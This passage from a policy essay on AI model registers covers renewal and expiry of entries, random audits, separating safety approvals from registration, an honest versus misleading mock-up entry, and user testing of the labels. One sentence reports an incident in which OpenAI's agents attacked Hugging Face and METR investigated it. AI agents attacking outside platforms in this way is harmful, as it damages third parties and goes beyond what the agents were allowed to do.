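The near-absence of recorded changes in China suggests that a register can't rely on developers to report every change. Entries could instead expire after a year, and a developer could be required to file again whenever it releases a new version or gives a model new abilities, such as running software. If the office suspends an entry, as the FDA can suspend a food plant's registration, it should keep the entry visible and mark it as suspended. If the entry were deleted, someone searching for it couldn't tell whether the company had lost its registration or never had one.

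McKernon and colleagues warn that frequent or detailed updates could slow AI development and discourage developers from complying. Such updates would be a real burden for a company that releases a new version every few weeks. The burden could be lighter if the developer had to update only the items that had changed and the entry showed which items still described an older version.

Renewal dates can also mislead. As with food plant registrations, "renewed in 2028" may only mean that somebody filled in a form that year. The wording "The developer last confirmed these details in March 2028" is clumsier but more accurate.

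### Random audits and a published error rate

Each year, the office could take a random sample of entries, compare the developers' claims with their internal records, and publish the percentage of entries with serious errors. The sample has to be random for the result to describe the whole register, which the audit of food plants could not do.

If an office audits 100 random entries from a register of several thousand and finds serious errors in 12, its best estimate is that 12% of all entries have serious errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 20%. Readers would learn more from a front-page notice giving that estimate than from a general disclaimer.

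Audits also deter lying if the fines are high enough. If the office audits 10% of entries once and catches every false claim in them, a developer that stands to gain $1 million from a false claim will lose money on average only if the fine exceeds $10 million. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information would take more than 27 years to reach that amount.

Outsiders can find some errors at little cost to the office. GLEIF, the foundation behind the company identifiers, publishes monthly reports on data quality and lets anyone with some proof challenge a record. Outsiders can only find errors this way if they can see the entries.

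New York's list may be short enough for auditors to check every entry, in which case sampling would make little sense. Publishing the error rate can also create false assurance. If auditors found errors in 3% of entries, some readers would conclude that the other 97% of models were safe, when the auditors had only confirmed that those entries matched the developers' records.

### A separate list for safety approvals

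A government that starts approving models should put the approvals in a separate list, with a different name and its own numbering. New York's law keeps registration separate from its safety duties.

Governor Hochul launched New York's testing center on the day the registration portal opened, so the publicity linked the two. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) quotes her as saying that the "stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word". That describes the center's purpose, but the registration list relies largely on what companies report. The state could easily have announced the two a few weeks apart.

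Separate lists can be inconvenient, as the FDA's several databases are for shoppers. A single search page could solve this by showing two results, such as "Description filed: yes" and "Safety approval: this government does not approve AI models".

### Two versions of one entry

A hypothetical company called Marrowby files a description of its model, Heron. The office confirms the company's legal name and checks nothing else. Here is a careless way to publish the result.

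| National AI Safety Register | |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron |
| Developer | Marrowby |
| Registration number | AIS-2028-0041 |
| Status | Active and compliant |
| Safety testing | Completed |
| Security | Meets industry standards |
| Incidents | None |

An official could defend each line, since Marrowby filed as required, completed some tests, and has reported no incidents. But most readers would probably conclude that the government had tested Heron and found it safe.

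The corrected version contains more information about the same model. Its heading is "AI models whose developers have filed a description", and the first line below is "This office has not tested Heron and does not know whether it is safe."

| Item | Entry | Who checked it | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's legal name | Marrowby Ltd | Checked by the office against the business registry | 4 March 2028 |
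| Training computation | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Stated by the developer | Heron 2.0, 4 March 2028 |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Two tests run; the developer reports no serious concern | Stated by the developer | Heron 2.0, 4 March 2028 |
| Protection against theft | Details withheld | Stated by the developer | Heron 2.0, 4 March 2028 |
| Accuracy of medical answers | No information | Not examined | None |
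| Incidents | None reported | Stated by the developer | 4 March 2028 |
| Penalties | $12,000 for filing late | Checked by the office | 16 March 2028 |
| Version now on sale | Heron 2.3; the test results above are for an older version | Stated by the developer | 9 September 2028 |
| Entry expires | 4 March 2029 | Set by the office | None |

This entry has no number for Marrowby to print on a brochure, since people can search by name. It is less attractive and takes longer to read, and some people will stop before they reach the line about Heron 2.3. The office could move that line to the top, but it would then draw attention away from the statement that nobody has tested the model.

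### Testing the entry before launch

The corrected version looks better, but its designers can't tell by looking whether the public will understand it, and legislators do not always require anyone to find out. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) gives California's frontier AI law only a partial rating for transparency. The law requires developers to disclose a lot, but it includes no check that readers understand what is disclosed.

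In a simple check, the office would show each participant one of the two versions, chosen at random, and ask which of these the government had checked: the company's name, its security, the test results, the accuracy of the model's answers, or none of them. Anyone who ticks the test results has made the mistake the office wants to prevent, but ticking "none" is also wrong, because the office did confirm the company's name. Counting both errors would show whether the new version helped people understand the register or just made them suspicious of it.

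Suppose 50% of people misread the careless version and the office wants to detect a fall to 40%. The number of people needed for each version is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.5, *p*₂ is 0.4 and *p̄* is their average, 0.45. The answer is about 390 people per version, or 780 in total. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would wrongly find a difference one time in 20 if the versions were equally clear. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. Smaller improvements need far more people. To detect a fall from 50% to 45%, the office would need nearly 1,600 per version.

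The padlock study suggests this would be cheap. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues paid each person $0.85 for a survey that typically took about six minutes, so 780 people would cost $663 before the recruitment company's fees. They excluded 319 people who failed an attention check, so the office should recruit perhaps 900.

Most customers will never open the register, so a third group could see only an advert that describes Heron as "listed by the national AI office". If this group makes many more mistakes than the people who saw the corrected entry, the office has evidence for restricting adverts. Business buyers should have their own test, although 390 purchasing managers per version would be harder to recruit than 390 members of the public.

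The office should decide beforehand what result would delay the launch. A fall from 50% to 40% would be an improvement, but two people in five would still believe that the government had checked the tests. The true share could be higher, because people probably read an entry more carefully in a survey than they would while shopping.

### Should the register check more instead?

Even if everyone understood the corrected entry, they would learn very little about whether Heron is safe. A critic could reasonably ask why the government put its effort into describing what it didn't know when it could have tested the model.

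McKernon and colleagues would answer that tests of AI safety are still too immature to support mandatory standards. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, argues that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm.

Singer and colleagues prefer the approach in California's law, under which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can verify what the companies claim. They think the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that officials learn enough about serious incidents. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on both of the registry proposals described earlier, has since joined the AI developer Anthropic. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Anthropic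 is one of the companies whose claims officials would be verifying.

The case for checking more starts with the poor record of disclaimers. If many people ignore an honest label, it may protect the authority from criticism more than it protects them from harm. An earlier report commissioned in California used the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary. ARI, an advocacy group, quotes this passage in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and worries that without a strong requirement for outside verification, officials will be able to enforce California's law only in fairly egregious cases.

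Verification is expensive, and the developer may pay for it. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated OpenAI with the company's own models, including one from the same family as those in the attack, using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free. METR may have had no practical alternative, but a public authority that wanted to verify many claims a year would need its own budget.

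California is trying to create a supply of independent AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws from September. One sets up a system for recognising organisations that can assess AI models, and The Next Web reports that the state must certify them by January 2028. The other creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by 1 January 2029, and that from then on unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the laws cover.

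A customer could also misread this register by taking "Audited by a California-registered AI auditor" as a finding about the model. Xinhua reports that the laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A company could have excellent controls and still have a model that gives bad medical advice. Each auditor's entry will need the same care as Heron's, including a note on whether the state tested the auditor's competence.

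The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposed both laws because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national safety requirements. The association's concern about duplicated work is reasonable, but it weakens once other governments are willing to accept the same audits.

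More checking can also increase false assurance while making people safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of models are sound. An honest register with no checks might leave people believing the figure is 75%, a gap of 5 points. Suppose instead that the government stops half of the unsound models, so that 82% of those on sale are sound, but publishes the results so badly that people believe 96% are. The gap has grown to 14 points, yet a buyer who picks a model at random is more likely to get a sound one. A government that cared only about false assurance would choose the first register, even though most buyers would be better off with the second. Buyers would do better than under either register if the government kept the checks and reported the results clearly.

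The authority should therefore label its register honestly however much it checks, and this is easy enough to do immediately. How much more it owes people depends on what it asks of them. New York's list is mainly there so that officials know whom to call, so an accurate heading may be enough. But if the law banned the use of unregistered models, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, a hospital would have good reason to rely on the list, and a disclaimer would be a poor substitute for checking.

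The first checks can verify a developer's report without settling whether the model is safe. An auditor could confirm that Marrowby ran both biological weapons tests on Heron 2.0, reported all the results and did not leave out a third test that went badly. Experts may still disagree about what score is good enough, but the office could truthfully change the label on that line from "stated by the developer" to "checked by the office", as long as it said it had checked the report and not the model.
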